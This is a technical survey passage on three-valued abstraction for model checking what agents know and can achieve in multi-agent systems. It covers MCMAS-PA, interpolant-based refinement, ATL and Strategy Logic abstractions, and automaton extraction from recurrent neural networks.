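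Must steps can sometimes supply the missing guarantee. In the original small system, A contains only the initial state and has a must step to B, so some real run enters B. The agent has only one local state, and x = 0 is ff at B. This proves that the agent does not know x = 0 at the start, even though the abstraction is not admissible. No must step leads from B to C, so this reasoning does not give the false verdict on x ≠ 3. Neither Lomuscio and Michaliszyn nor Belardinelli and Lomuscio use must steps this way.

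### An example with integers

Belardinelli and Lomuscio illustrate their method on a system with infinitely many states. Agent 1 holds an integer x and agent 2 an integer y. Both numbers start at 0, and at every step each agent tries to raise or lower its own by 1. The environment is supposed to synchronise the agents so that the two numbers move together at (x, y) = (−4, −2) and at (5, 3). The claim is that whenever x ≤ 3, agent 1 knows that y ≤ 3.

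As printed, the rules make this claim false. They allow the run

(0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4),

at the end of which x is 2 and y is 4. The environment permits a move if "x = −4 exactly when y = −2" or "x = 5 exactly when y = 3". At (1, 3) the first condition holds, since both its halves are false, so y can pass 3 while x is far from 5.

Changing "or" to "and", which is presumably what Belardinelli and Lomuscio intended, blocks that move and makes the claim true. But the system then stops for ever once it is at (1, 3) or (−1, 3), so neither state can be reached from the other. Both belong to the same abstract state (−4 < x ≤ 3 and y = 3), so the abstraction is not admissible, although the paper asserts that every state is reachable from every other.

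The corrected claim still evaluates to tt, and this result is sound. Proofs of knowledge require only that the abstract system include every real point, and their soundness argument does not use admissibility. The example therefore tests only proofs of knowledge, which two-valued abstraction could already handle, and not proofs of ignorance.

The method has other limits, most of which Belardinelli and Lomuscio point out. They give no algorithm for choosing a cover, and checking whether concrete states are reachable from each other can be as hard as the original problem. They leave refinement and an implementation to later work. Their logic has common and distributed knowledge (what a group would know by pooling its information) but no temporal operators. They note that admissibility is not enough to preserve temporal properties in general. The logic can still handle "the agent never learns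 q", because a formula counts as true of a system only if it is true at every reachable state.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives the values of two formulas in the original small system at x = 0, where the agent knows that x ≠ 3 and does not know that x = 0:

| Semantics | Cells | K(x ≠ 3) | K(x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two-valued | nothing merged | true | false |
| Ordinary, two-valued | A, B, C | false (wrong) | false |
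| Lomuscio and Michaliszyn | nothing merged | tt | uu |
| Lomuscio and Michaliszyn | A, B, C | uu | uu |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | {0}, {1}, reachable states only | tt | ff |
| Belardinelli and Lomuscio | nothing merged | tt | ff |
| Belardinelli and Lomuscio | A, B, C, not admissible | ff (wrong) | ff |
| Belardinelli and Lomuscio | {0, 1}, {2}, {3}, admissible | tt | uu |

The uu verdicts on K(x = 0) in the third and last rows have different causes. In the last row, the abstraction merges 0 with 1, so the atom x = 0 is itself undefined at the only reachable cell. Splitting that cell gives ff, but in the third row there is nothing left to split.

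## Predicate abstraction in a working tool, 2016, and refinement after an undefined answer

The semantics of 2015 and 2016 specify when a verdict on an abstract system is sound, but someone still has to build that system. In 2016, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn implemented their version of the rules in MCMAS-PA, a program that builds the abstract system automatically. It extends MCMAS to systems with unbounded integer variables, and therefore infinitely many states, which MCMAS cannot accept. No algorithm can settle every question about such systems, or even every safety property, so the tool must sometimes answer uu.

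### From program text to verdict

MCMAS-PA works in five steps:

1. For each agent, collect predicates from its protocol, from the definitions of the atoms and from the formula, keeping only those that mention no other agent's variables.
2. Form the agent's abstract local states. Each is a combination of predicates and negated predicates that at least one concrete local state satisfies.
3. Compute the agent's may transitions.
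4. Work out which actions have a guaranteed result.
5. Check the formula on the resulting finite system, using the three-valued rules.

Steps 1 and 3 use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula containing arithmetic has a solution. In step 1, the tool drops a condition if the solver finds it equivalent to a predicate already on the list, or to the negation of one. For example, it drops "counter > 0" if "counter ≤ 0" is already on the list. The tool doesn't list comparisons between variables of different agents, so atoms of that kind are undefined in the abstract system.

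Because each agent has its own list of predicates, the usual definition of indistinguishability still applies. An agent cannot tell two abstract states apart if it satisfies the same predicates in both.

In step 3, the tool first tries to translate the program's rules directly, replacing each condition with its predicate or leaving it out. For each abstract state, it then uses the solver to find any may transitions still missing. This takes more time than anything else the tool does.

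In step 5, the tool uses a version of the 2015 algorithm that stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. K_i φ is again ff only where φ is ff, and it is tt where φ is tt at every abstract state that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one.

A verdict of tt is sound only if these abstract states include a partner for every reachable concrete state. The checker must therefore start from the initial abstract states and follow the may transitions of all the agents until no new states appear. Must transitions alone can miss reachable states. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and can rise by 1 at each step, and the abstraction merges the values 1 to 9 into one state. No must transition leads from that state to 10, because only 9 can step to 10. A checker that followed only must transitions would never reach 10, and would wrongly report that an agent that cannot see the counter knows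 its value stays below 10.

### Actions with a guaranteed result

Step 4 matters for claims about what agents can bring about. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn give the example of an agent with four local states and one action. The action takes s1 to s3 or s4, takes s2 to s3, and leaves s3 and s4 unchanged. The predicates merge s1 with s2. There is a must transition from {s1, s2} to {s3}, since both states can step to s3. But the agent cannot ensure that it reaches s3 next, because from s1 it may end up in s4.

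The definition therefore lets an agent rely on an action in an abstract state only if every local state there allows the action and all of them can step to the same abstract states. In the example, s1 can step to two abstract states and s2 to only one, so the agent cannot rely on the action.

To test this condition, the solver would have to decide whether something is true of every local state that satisfies the predicates. Such questions are undecidable in general, and CVC4, the solver the researchers used, could not answer any of practical use. The tool applies a simpler test, under which the agent can rely on an action if that action has exactly one may transition from the abstract state.

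The simpler test is sound. The predicates include every condition in the agent's protocol, so all local states in the same abstract state allow the same actions. If an action can lead from these local states to only one abstract state, it leads there from all of them. The test can reject actions that the exact definition accepts, but this can only change a definite verdict to uu. For example, tossing a coin can lead from every local state to both "heads" and "tails", so the exact definition accepts it, but the tool rejects it because it has two may transitions.

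### Trains and numbers

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn tested the tool on two systems. In the first, two trains travel in opposite directions on circular tracks that merge in several tunnels. Each tunnel has a controller that admits one train at a time and keeps an unbounded count of which train has crossed more often. The tool confirmed four claims:

- Train A knows that it may be able to stay in its initial position for ever.
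- Train A knows that it and the controller may be able to get it into the first tunnel.
- The controller may be able to keep train B from ever getting ahead of train A in the number of times each has entered the tunnel.
- Train B may not be able to force train A into the tunnel.

In the second system, a sender transmits integers to a receiver over a perfect line. To send the value v, the sender performs the corresponding action v times. When it has sent all the numbers, its status changes from "busy" to "done". The tool also confirmed that whenever the receiver's status is "done", the receiver knows that the sender's is too.

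| System | Abstract states | Building the abstraction (s) | Checking it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tunnel | 6 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| 4 tunnels | 400 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 tunnels | 8,192 | 78 | 0.36 |
| 10 tunnels | 123,904 | 1,477 | 0.9 |
| 2 integers | 6 | 0.55 | under 0.1 |
| 8 integers | 992 | 20.8 | 0.15 |
| 14 integers | 65,280 | 406 | 0.53 |
| 20 integers | 4,192,256 | 5,903 | 3.7 |

In the largest case of each system, building the abstraction takes more than 99.9% of the time. Koleini and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance in their access control experiments.

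Abstraction makes these systems finite, but it does not stop state explosion. With n tunnels, for n ≥ 2, the first system has exactly (n + 1)²·2^n abstract states. We would expect this number if each train has n + 1 positions and each controller's infinite counter is reduced to a single yes-or-no predicate. Each added tunnel still doubles the combinations of predicate values. In the second system, starting from four integers, each addition of two more multiplies the number of states by about four.

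The experiments are less informative about knowledge than about ability. The knowledge operator makes no difference in the first claim about the trains, because whether train A can stay where it is depends only on its own position, which it always knows. The second claim is slightly more demanding, since it has to hold wherever train B is and whatever the counter shows. Only the claim about the receiver concerns what one agent knows about another's local state. It is in ACTLK, so the two-valued preservation theorem of Cohen and colleagues would have covered it. The experiments include no claim that an agent does not know something.

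### Two undefined answers

The tool could not decide whether a controller and train A can bring the counter to 10. They can, by letting train A through often enough, but the abstraction merges the values 1 to 9 into one cell. Letting the train through moves the counter from 9 to 10, but from any value between 1 and 8 the counter stays in the cell. The cell therefore has two may transitions, one to itself and one to 10, and neither is a must transition. The exact definition would reject the action too, so the simplified test did not cause the undefined answer. Giving each of the nine values its own cell would make the formula tt.

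The tool also returned uu for the claim that the sender and receiver may be able to finish the transmission. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn explain that, with a single number to send, the abstraction merges all its positive values into one state, where the only action is to keep sending, and this produces a loop. If the sender counts the number down, the merged state has no must transition to 0, because only the value 1 leads there in one step.

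They leave this case to future refinement. But if the numbers can be arbitrarily large, no finite list of predicates will be enough. Splitting off the value 1 leaves the same problem in the cell {2, 3, 4, …}, and the same happens after every later split. More generally, to prove that agents can reach a goal, the checker works backwards from it, one step per round. With N abstract states it needs at most N rounds, so a proof would show that the transmission can always finish within N steps, but a sender with a number larger than N needs more.

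### Finding where the uncertainty starts

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, in *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), propose a way to continue after an undefined answer. In the paper's abstract, they call the candidates for refinement "failure states". More precisely, the uncertainty begins at a failure pair, which consists of an abstract state c and a formula φ that is uu at c even though every smaller formula its value depends on is tt or ff at the relevant states.

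The search for a failure pair starts at the state and formula with the undefined answer, and works inwards:

- If the formula is an atom, stop.
- If it is a negation, move to the formula inside. If it is an "or", move to the first part that is undefined.
- If it is about the next step, look at the formula inside at every successor of c. If it is undefined at one of them, move there. Otherwise stop.
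- If it is K_i ψ, look at ψ at every abstract state that agent i cannot distinguish from c. If it is undefined at one of them, move there. Otherwise stop.

Operators that look further ahead, such as "always" and "eventually", reduce to repeated next steps, and common knowledge reduces to repeated individual knowledge. The search always ends because the formula and the abstract system are both finite.

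In the small system from the earlier sections, K(x ≠ 3) is uu at A. The agent cannot distinguish A from B or C, and x ≠ 3 is tt at A and B and ff at C. All three values are definite, so A and K(x ≠ 3) form a failure pair. Likewise, in every failure pair for knowledge, ψ is tt at c and ff at some other abstract state where the agent has the same abstract local state.

If the search ends at an atom, that atom must compare variables of different agents, because each agent's list already contains the atoms about that agent alone. The method cannot refine such an atom, but Belardinelli and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice.

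### New predicates from interpolants

To get rid of a failure pair, the method adds a predicate to one agent's list. It finds the predicate by interpolation. Suppose two formulas P and Q cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant for them is a formula I such that

- P implies I;
- I and Q cannot both be true;
- I contains only variables that occur in both P and Q.

For example, let

P: x = 3 and y = x + 2
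Q: y = z and z < 0.

P makes y equal to 5 and Q makes it negative, so they conflict. The only variable they share is y, and both y ≥ 0 and y = 5 are interpolants. An interpolant expresses a reason for the conflict in terms both sides share, and there is usually more than one.

If the failure pair is about the next step, the method takes an abstract transition that contributes to the uncertainty. It looks for an agent with a local state l at the start of the transition and a local state l′ at its end, where the agent cannot step from l to l′. P describes l and the step, and Q describes l′. Their interpolant is a condition on the agent's next local state that separates l′ from the states the agent can reach from l in one step. The method adds this condition to the agent's predicates and builds a new abstraction.

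If the failure pair is about knowledge, the method picks two local states that the agent's current predicates merge, and separates them with an interpolant. In the lamp example, P is "the agent's state is light" and Q is "the agent's state is dark". The interpolant "light" restores the agent's knowledge in one round. Choosing an interpolant is harder if the agent has a sensor that shows a brightness from 1 to 4, and the lamp is on when the sensor shows 3 or more. If the method picks the readings 1 and 4, then "at most 1", "at most 2" and "at most 3" are all interpolants, but only "at most 2" separates the readings where the lamp is off from those where it is on.

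Repeated refinement of this kind does not always decide K_i ψ, even for finite systems, although Belardinelli and colleagues argue that it can eventually do so. The agent in the small system has only one local state, so the method has nothing to separate and returns its list of predicates unchanged. The agent does know x ≠ 3, but the problem is in the merged states of the environment. The two-run test of the earlier refinement methods would have found it, whereas this rule looks only at the agent's local states. The method also cannot decide K_i ψ if ψ is true and the agent does not know it, because K_i ψ is then uu even on the concrete system.

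Two of this paper's definitions are also weaker than those in the tool paper. One counts every combination of abstract local states as possible, whether or not any run reaches it. This is sound for proofs of knowledge, but it discards everything an agent knows because certain states are unreachable. K(x ≠ 3) would remain uu in the small system even with nothing merged, since x = 3 would still count as possible. The claim about the receiver would also become uu, because "sender busy, receiver done" would be one of the combinations.

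The other definition lets an agent rely on any action that all the merged local states allow, even if those states cannot all step to the same abstract states. As printed, it makes "the agent can ensure that it is in s3 next" tt at {s1, s2} in the four-state example, although the formula is false at s1. The preservation theorem therefore needs the stricter definition from the tool paper.

### What the auction needed

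Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate the method on an auction. Bids start at 0 and rise by 1, and each bidder i stops bidding beyond a limit m_i. When a round passes without a bid, the auctioneer sells the item. The researchers check whether the bidders can arrange to buy the item for 1 within two rounds, and whether the bidders have common knowledge that the auction will end.

They report that the first claim is tt on the initial abstraction. This requires the predicate "latest bid = 1" for the auctioneer, which the method would collect from the claim but the printed list leaves out. The second claim is undefined. For a bidder with a limit of 10, the initial predicates merge the bids 1 to 9 into one cell. This cell has a may transition to itself, so the bidding could apparently go on for ever.

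The search ends at a failure pair about the next step, and the method considers the transition from the cell {1, …, 9} to the cell of bids of 10 or more. Writing b for the latest bid and b′ for the next one, it picks the states b = 1 and b′ = 10:

P: b = 1 and b′ = b + 1
Q: b′ = 10.

P gives b ≤ 1 and b′ ≤ b + 1, and adding these gives b′ ≤ 2. This contradicts Q, which gives b′ ≥ 10. The interpolant is b′ ≤ 2, the part of this argument that comes from P, so the bidder gets the new predicate "latest bid ≤ 2".

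This splits {1, …, 9} into {1, 2} and {3, …, 9}, which still doesn't decide the claim. Any cell that contains two consecutive bids has a may transition to itself, so refinement has to continue until every bid below the limit has its own cell. Separating the nine values takes eight predicates, and a limit of 1,000 would take 998. The claim then becomes tt. (This follows the description of the auctioneer above. In the printed abstraction, the auction stays open if nobody bids in the first round, so it could stay open for ever and the claim would be false.)

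The choice of interpolant matters here too, because b′ ≤ 9 would also have qualified but only repeats the predicate "latest bid < 10", which was already on the list.

Refinement eventually lists all the bids up to each bidder's limit. The auction formally has infinitely many states, but no bid goes far above the highest limit, so a programmer who knew this could have declared a bounded variable and used MCMAS. The method spares the programmer from working out the bound. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn give this as one reason for allowing unbounded variables, since a variable's true range can be hard to find.

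The example doesn't test refinement for knowledge. The auction ends on every run, and whatever is true at every reachable point is common knowledge. The failure pair is about the next step, so the rule for separating an agent's local states is never used.

The splitting rule that Lomuscio and Michaliszyn proposed in 2015 is simpler. It finds the smallest part of the formula that is undefined at some cell with several concrete states, and splits all the cells where that part is undefined. In the auction, it could separate the bids 1 to 9 in one round instead of eight. It always stops on finite systems, but it may split far more than necessary. In the 32-bit transmission protocol, it broke a single cell into all its concrete states. It also cannot handle a cell with infinitely many states, because it would have to list them. Refinement with interpolants adds one predicate for one agent at a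 time and keeps the abstraction finite, but it may never end on an infinite system.

### The evidence, and the tool today

The evidence for predicate abstraction of knowledge in general multi-agent systems is thin. MCMAS-PA was tested on only two systems, one adapted from a widely studied train example. The auction example was worked out by hand because the refinement method had no implementation when the paper appeared. Belardinelli and colleagues planned to write one but expected it to be challenging, since several steps don't specify which states or transitions to pick, and a tool would need good heuristics for these choices.

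Lomuscio and Michaliszyn state that "no comparison can be made" because they knew of no other model checker for multi-agent systems with infinitely many states. Lomuscio and colleagues did compare MCMAS itself with other checkers on a common case study. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn could have made a partial comparison for MCMAS-PA too, by capping the controllers' counters at some large number to make the train system finite and then trying ordinary MCMAS on it. They report no such test, so it is unclear at what size the abstraction begins to save time.

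SAIL, the Imperial College London group behind MCMAS, still actively maintains the base tool, according to its *Software* page. Its *Extensions for MCMAS* page offers four variants for other logics and methods, and its *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* page offers three more, including one for systems with an unbounded number of agents. Neither page listed MCMAS-PA in early 2026.

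## Three-valued abstraction moves to strategic ability, 2017 to 2026

After 2016, several of the researchers behind three-valued abstraction for knowledge turned to what agents can bring about when each sees only part of the state. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F goal means that the agents in team Γ have a strategy that eventually makes "goal" true, whatever the other agents do. A strategy assigns actions to each member, and it must assign the same action at points that the member cannot tell apart.

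### One strategy for places that look alike

The ATLK methods of 2015 and 2016 dropped this last requirement. This makes a difference when, for example, a robot must turn left at one junction and right at the next to reach its goal, and a wrong turn leaves it lost for good. If the junctions look the same and the robot has no memory, it has only two strategies, "always left" and "always right", and both fail. So ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F goal is false at the first junction. But ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩X⟨⟨robot⟩⟩X goal, where X means "at the next state", is true there because the second operator lets the robot choose a new strategy after its first turn.

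This rules out the standard shortcut of computing "eventually" by repeating the next-step operator, which many checkers and the abstraction of Ball and Kupferman use. The shortcut is correct if agents see the whole state, but here it would give the wrong result that the robot can reach its goal.

If each junction now has a different sign, the robot can tell them apart and reach the goal by turning left at one and right at the other. An abstraction that merges the robot's local states removes this strategy, just as merging "light" with "dark" removed knowledge in the lamp example.

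### Underestimating and overestimating a team

Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2017), in *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information*, use two kinds of strategy. Must-strategies underestimate what a team can do, and may-strategies overestimate it. A formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩φ is

- tt if the team has a must-strategy for which φ is tt on every possible path;
- ff if, for every may-strategy, φ is ff on some guaranteed path;
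- uu otherwise.

If nothing is merged, this gives the same answers as ordinary ATL, which was not true of Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's semantics.

The abstraction merges each agent's local states separately, as the quotient of Cohen and colleagues does. The paper's example, which resembles the train system used to test MCMAS-PA, has one tunnel and an unbounded count for each train. If both trains are waiting, the one with the lower count goes first. The abstract controller records only whether the first train's count is lower than, equal to or higher than the second's, which leaves 162 global states.

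Belardinelli and Lomuscio state that both tt and ff carry over to the concrete system for formulas about a single team. The reason for tt is that a real agent can follow any abstract strategy by ignoring the differences between merged local states, provided those states allow the same actions.

The claim about ff fails if the abstraction merges the team's own local states. If all of the robot's local states are merged, the abstract robot has only two strategies, "always left" and "always right". Both fail, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F goal is ff, although the real robot can read the signs and reach its goal. The proof builds the abstract strategy one step at a time along a path, which can require two different actions in the same abstract local state. The train example avoids the problem when the team is a single train, because only the controller's states are merged. The paper leaves refinement and a tool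 to future work.

### Knowledge as a kind of ability

ATL has no knowledge operator, but under the subjective reading its formulas still depend on what agents know, because a strategy has to succeed from every point that some member of the team cannot distinguish from the present one. Under the objective reading, which Belardinelli and Lomuscio mainly use, a strategy only has to succeed from the present point.

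The formula "ψ U φ" (ψ until φ) is true of a path if φ holds at some state on it and ψ holds at every earlier state. So "φ U φ" is true of a path exactly when φ holds at its first state. The choice of strategy makes no difference, because the first state is fixed before the agent acts. Under the subjective reading, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩(φ U φ) therefore means that φ is true at every state agent i cannot distinguish from the present one, which is the definition of K_i φ.

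The three-valued rules also bring back the old problem with ignorance. They make ⟨⟨i⟩⟩(φ U φ) ff if φ is ff at some abstract state that agent i cannot rule out. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn rejected the same rule for K_i φ in 2015, and it again gives the wrong verdict on K(x ≠ 3) in the small system with cells A, B and C.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio add a condition for the subjective reading that excludes this case. Every abstract point that a team member cannot rule out must represent a reachable concrete point that the member also cannot rule out. C represents no reachable point, so the abstraction of the small system fails the condition. As before, merging states does not guarantee that such a concrete point exists. They state without proof that the condition is sufficient. Their theorem also covers only one team at a time, so it does not apply to nested claims about two agents, such as K_i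 K_j φ.

### Merging states by common knowledge

No algorithm can decide every ATL question when agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. *An Abstraction-based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, 2019) proposes a partial solution. The method merges two states whenever they are connected by a chain of states in which each state looks the same as the next to at least one member of the team. The same chains define common knowledge.

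In the resulting abstract system, every agent sees the whole abstract state, so ATL is decidable in polynomial time. Both tt and ff carry over to the concrete system for formulas about the chosen team. A strategy that works in the abstract system also works in the concrete one, because it never depends on a difference that a team member cannot see. ff carries over partly because the abstract team remembers every cell it has passed through, so it can copy the choices of any concrete strategy along each sequence of must steps.

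If the model contains only reachable states and an atom is tt at a cell, the team has common knowledge of the atom from its current observations. The specification language, ATL*, has no operator for common knowledge.

In the paper's example, two trains choose tracks and a controller must select the matching combination. Train 1 and the controller form the team. Train 1 cannot distinguish state s1 from s2, and the controller cannot distinguish s2 from s3, so all three states share a cell. An atom marking train 1's preferred outcomes is true at s1 and s2 but false at s3, so it is uu at the cell. The claim that the team can reach a preferred outcome and then an agreement before returning to the start is also uu there.

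Refinement uses the team's own actions to separate states. The controller has to choose one action to reach s2 and another to reach s3, so a single strategy can never lead to both. The two states can therefore go into separate cells, even though the controller cannot distinguish them by observation. Separating s3 from the other two states gives the claim the value tt. The original system has eight states, the first abstraction has five, and the refined one has six.

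Since the original problem is undecidable, refinement may never produce a definite answer. The user also has to choose which cell to split, and the paper reports no experiments. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone published a longer paper on an abstraction-refinement framework for strategic properties under imperfect information in 2023.

### Strategies as objects

Strategy Logic has variables for strategies, so it can express that a group of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. ATL cannot express this. A Strategy Logic formula can contain "there is a strategy x" or "for all strategies y", and then assign x or y to an agent. This makes model checking so slow in the worst case that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time.

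*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extends may and must to Strategy Logic and proves that definite verdicts carry over. But it drops imperfect information. Its models have no indistinguishability relations, so every agent sees the whole state. A knowledge operator would add nothing, because every agent would know every truth.

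They tested the method on a scheduler that gives several processes access to a shared resource, one at a time. An expert chose the abstraction, which merges all states where at least one process is waiting. With nine processes, this reduces 2,817 states to 12. Building the abstract system took 1,087 seconds, and checking it took under 30. Without abstraction, the check took about an hour with three processes and exceeded the three-hour limit with four.

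The system with three processes has only 21 states, so the hour was due to the difficulty of checking the logic, not to state explosion. The claim being checked was that two processes never hold the resource together, whatever strategies the agents use. This is equivalent to their never doing so on any path, which is an ordinary AG formula. A temporal logic checker could verify it on 2,817 states without abstraction.

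Belardinelli and colleagues also tested 10,000 randomly generated formulas on the scheduler, and the same abstraction gave a definite answer for 83% of them. This result is more informative about Strategy Logic as a whole, though random formulas may not resemble the ones engineers want to check.

### When "knowledge" is a variable

Most of these methods build the abstract system from the full list of concrete states. The scheduler experiment stopped at nine processes because the concrete system with ten did not fit in memory. In *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) avoid building that list by editing each agent's description directly. The user picks a variable to remove, and the program works out which values the variable may have at each stage of the agent's behaviour. The program then replaces each step that uses the variable with one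 copy for each possible value.

In their introductory example, a voter picks one of three candidates and then either shows a coercer proof of her vote or refuses. Once the program has removed the variable that stores her choice, the step "show proof" becomes three steps, one for each candidate. The result is the may version of the model, an over-approximation that can prove universal temporal claims. The must version uses only values that the variable is sure to take, and can refute such claims. The paper leaves strategic ability to future work.

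The example includes claims about what the coercer knows, but "K_voted" is an ordinary variable that records the proof he has seen. If there is only one candidate and the voter refuses to show proof, the coercer knows, in the sense used so far, how she voted. She votes for that candidate on every run where she refuses, but K_voted still has its initial value, 0.

Treating knowledge as a variable makes abstraction much easier. "The coercer never learns the vote" becomes AG(K_voted = 0), a universal claim about an atom, so a proof of it in the abstract model carries over to the concrete one. Such a proof shows that nobody reveals the vote to the coercer, but he may still be able to work it out.

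In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Jamroga and colleagues extend the method to systems with clocks, where a specification can include deadlines. They keep only the may version because they consider the must version of little practical use. Their test case is based on Estonian elections, with different time limits for postal, internet and paper voting. They check whether abstaining is the only way voters can escape a coercer's punishment. The coercer acts on the receipts voters show him, so this specification does not need a knowledge operator either.

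The table compares the strongest abstraction in each election experiment with the original system, for three candidates:

| System | Original states | Abstract states | Most voters without abstraction | Most voters with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal voting, 5 voters | 5.2 million | 42,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Estonian voting, 4 voters | 79 million | 400,000 | 4 | 6 |

For postal voting, the claim was that counted votes never outnumber the ballot packages sent, and that packages never outnumber voters. With five voters, the check took 25 seconds on the original system. Abstraction reduced this to 0.4 seconds, plus 0.2 seconds to build the abstract system. Jamroga and Kim say that abstraction raised the limit from six voters to nine, but in their measurements the checks ran out of memory at those sizes.

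The must version was less useful. It reduced the number of states even more, but the checker found violations almost immediately without it.

### Tools for abstraction and tools for knowledge

The program EasyAbstract implements variable removal for UPPAAL, an established model checker for timed systems, and Kim and colleagues used a modified version of it. The prototype for Strategy Logic instead passes its abstract systems to extensions of MCMAS. It turns each three-valued system into two ordinary ones, one for proving the formula and one for refuting it.

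*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) shows that such translations also work for ATL* with many more truth values, and that the computation required grows only linearly with the number of values. It treats may and must abstraction as a special case. Its logic has no knowledge operator, although the paper cites earlier work that added one to a many-valued temporal logic.

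MCMAS-SLK, one of the MCMAS extensions that the Strategy Logic prototype builds on, accepts knowledge operators. Belardinelli and colleagues used it only for formulas without them, and their preservation theorem does not cover knowledge. To cover it, they would need to put indistinguishability back into the models and give a sound rule for when "does not know" is preserved.

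## Building a finite abstraction of a neural network's internal state

In the systems covered so far, an engineer specified each agent's local states and the rules for moving between them. A trained neural network's internal state is a list of numbers, and training does not label what they stand for. The earlier methods can check what the network "knows" in a given state only after someone has built a finite model of its internal state.

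Recurrent neural networks are a natural place to start because they already work much like agents. A recurrent network takes its inputs one at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state h. Each input x changes the hidden state by a fixed rule learned in training, h′ = f(h, x). We can therefore treat the network as an agent whose local state is h and whose environment is the source of its inputs. The network knows whatever is true at every reachable point with the same h.

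### Conditions on the finite model

A finite model divides the possible hidden states into cells. The preservation theorem for ACTLK applies if the model simulates the network together with its environment. The conditions on initial states and atoms are usually easy to meet, and the condition on knowledge holds if the cells do not overlap. The condition on steps is difficult to meet because the model needs all the may transitions between cells for every possible input, including those that start from hidden states nobody has observed, unless we can prove that no run reaches those states.

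### A network with one number

Take a network whose hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0 and changes by the rule

h′ = h/2 + x/2, where each input x is 0 or 1.

In binary, the digits of h after the point are the inputs in reverse order. For example, the inputs 1, 1, 0 give h = 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. If the last input was 1, h is at least ½. If it was 0, h is half of a number below 1, so it is less than ½. The network therefore always knows its last input (counting it as 0 before any input arrives).

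Suppose we now merge the hidden states into two cells, [0, ½) and [½, 1]. The upper cell contains h = 1, which no run reaches, since n ones in a row only bring h to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But input 0 takes 1 to ½, which is also in the upper cell. The model therefore has a step from the upper cell to itself for input 0, which creates a spurious point where the hidden state is in the upper cell and the last input was 0. Real runs reach the same cell with last input 1, so the network no longer seems to know its last input.

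Giving the number 1 its own cell repairs this:

| Cell | Input 0 leads to | Input 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| [0, ½) | [0, ¼), inside the first cell | [½, ¾), inside the second cell |
| [½, 1) | [¼, ½), inside the first cell | [¾, 1), inside the second cell |
| {1} | ½, in the second cell | 1, in the third cell |

No step leads from the first two cells to the third, so the third is unreachable. The last input is then 0 at every reachable point in the first cell and 1 at every reachable point in the second, so the network again knows the last input.

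### Automata from sampled runs

Here the update rule is simple enough that we can work out by hand where each cell leads. For a trained network, the older approach is to run it on many inputs and observe which states it moves between. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces this approach to Giles and colleagues, who in 1991 and 1992 grouped nearby hidden states into clusters and used the clusters as the states of a finite automaton. The method worked well on networks trained on small artificial languages that finite automata can recognise. In 1996, Casey proved that if a network robustly learns such a language, the structure of its hidden states must match the automaton.

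However, sampled runs do not satisfy the condition on steps. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* keeps only the most common transition for each cluster and input symbol, and splits clusters to resolve conflicts, which makes sense for building a compact deterministic machine. But a proof of knowledge depends on rare transitions as much as common ones, because any of them may lead to the only point where φ is false.

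Omlin and Giles proposed a different division in 1996, cutting the range of each hidden number into equal intervals. Their method explores the cells from the starting state and computes each cell's transitions from the first hidden state it reaches there. With two intervals, the one-number network gives the cells [0, ½) and [½, 1], with 0 and ½ as the sampled states. Input 0 takes both to the lower cell and input 1 takes both to the upper cell, so the extracted automaton records the last input exactly. The automaton lacks the two-cell abstraction's spurious step only because the method never sampled h = 1, and the method would have extracted the same automaton even if a run could reach 1.

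Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) made the search for errors more systematic in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They use L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether the language contains a given word and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a word that it misclassifies.

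Running the network answers the first kind of question. For the second, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a coarse division of the hidden states, which begins as a single cell. When the two disagree about a word, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton misclassified the word, L\* receives it as a counterexample. Otherwise the division is too coarse, and the method splits one cell in two. As in CEGAR, the method splits a cell only after finding an error, so the number of cells grows slowly regardless of the hidden state's dimension.

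They tested the method on networks trained to recognise languages defined by random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet. The networks had two layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. Within 30 seconds, the method produced automata that agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random words on average, even for words of 1,000 letters. Of all 54 experiments of this type, which also included smaller automata and another type of network, 36 recovered the target language exactly. On these networks, the division into equal intervals had not produced a complete automaton after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

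The method also finds real mistakes. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new mistakes in 400 seconds. The network itself classifies every counterexample, so each one belongs to a real run, which makes the method useful for showing that a point is reachable.

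An automaton extracted from a network cannot show that a point is unreachable. Weiss and colleagues note that even when the automaton and the division into cells agree, both may differ from the network. In one experiment, the two agreed when the automaton had only two states, but that automaton matched the network poorly. Even an automaton that is right about 99.9% of words cannot be treated as an over-approximation, because the remaining words may lead to points it leaves out.

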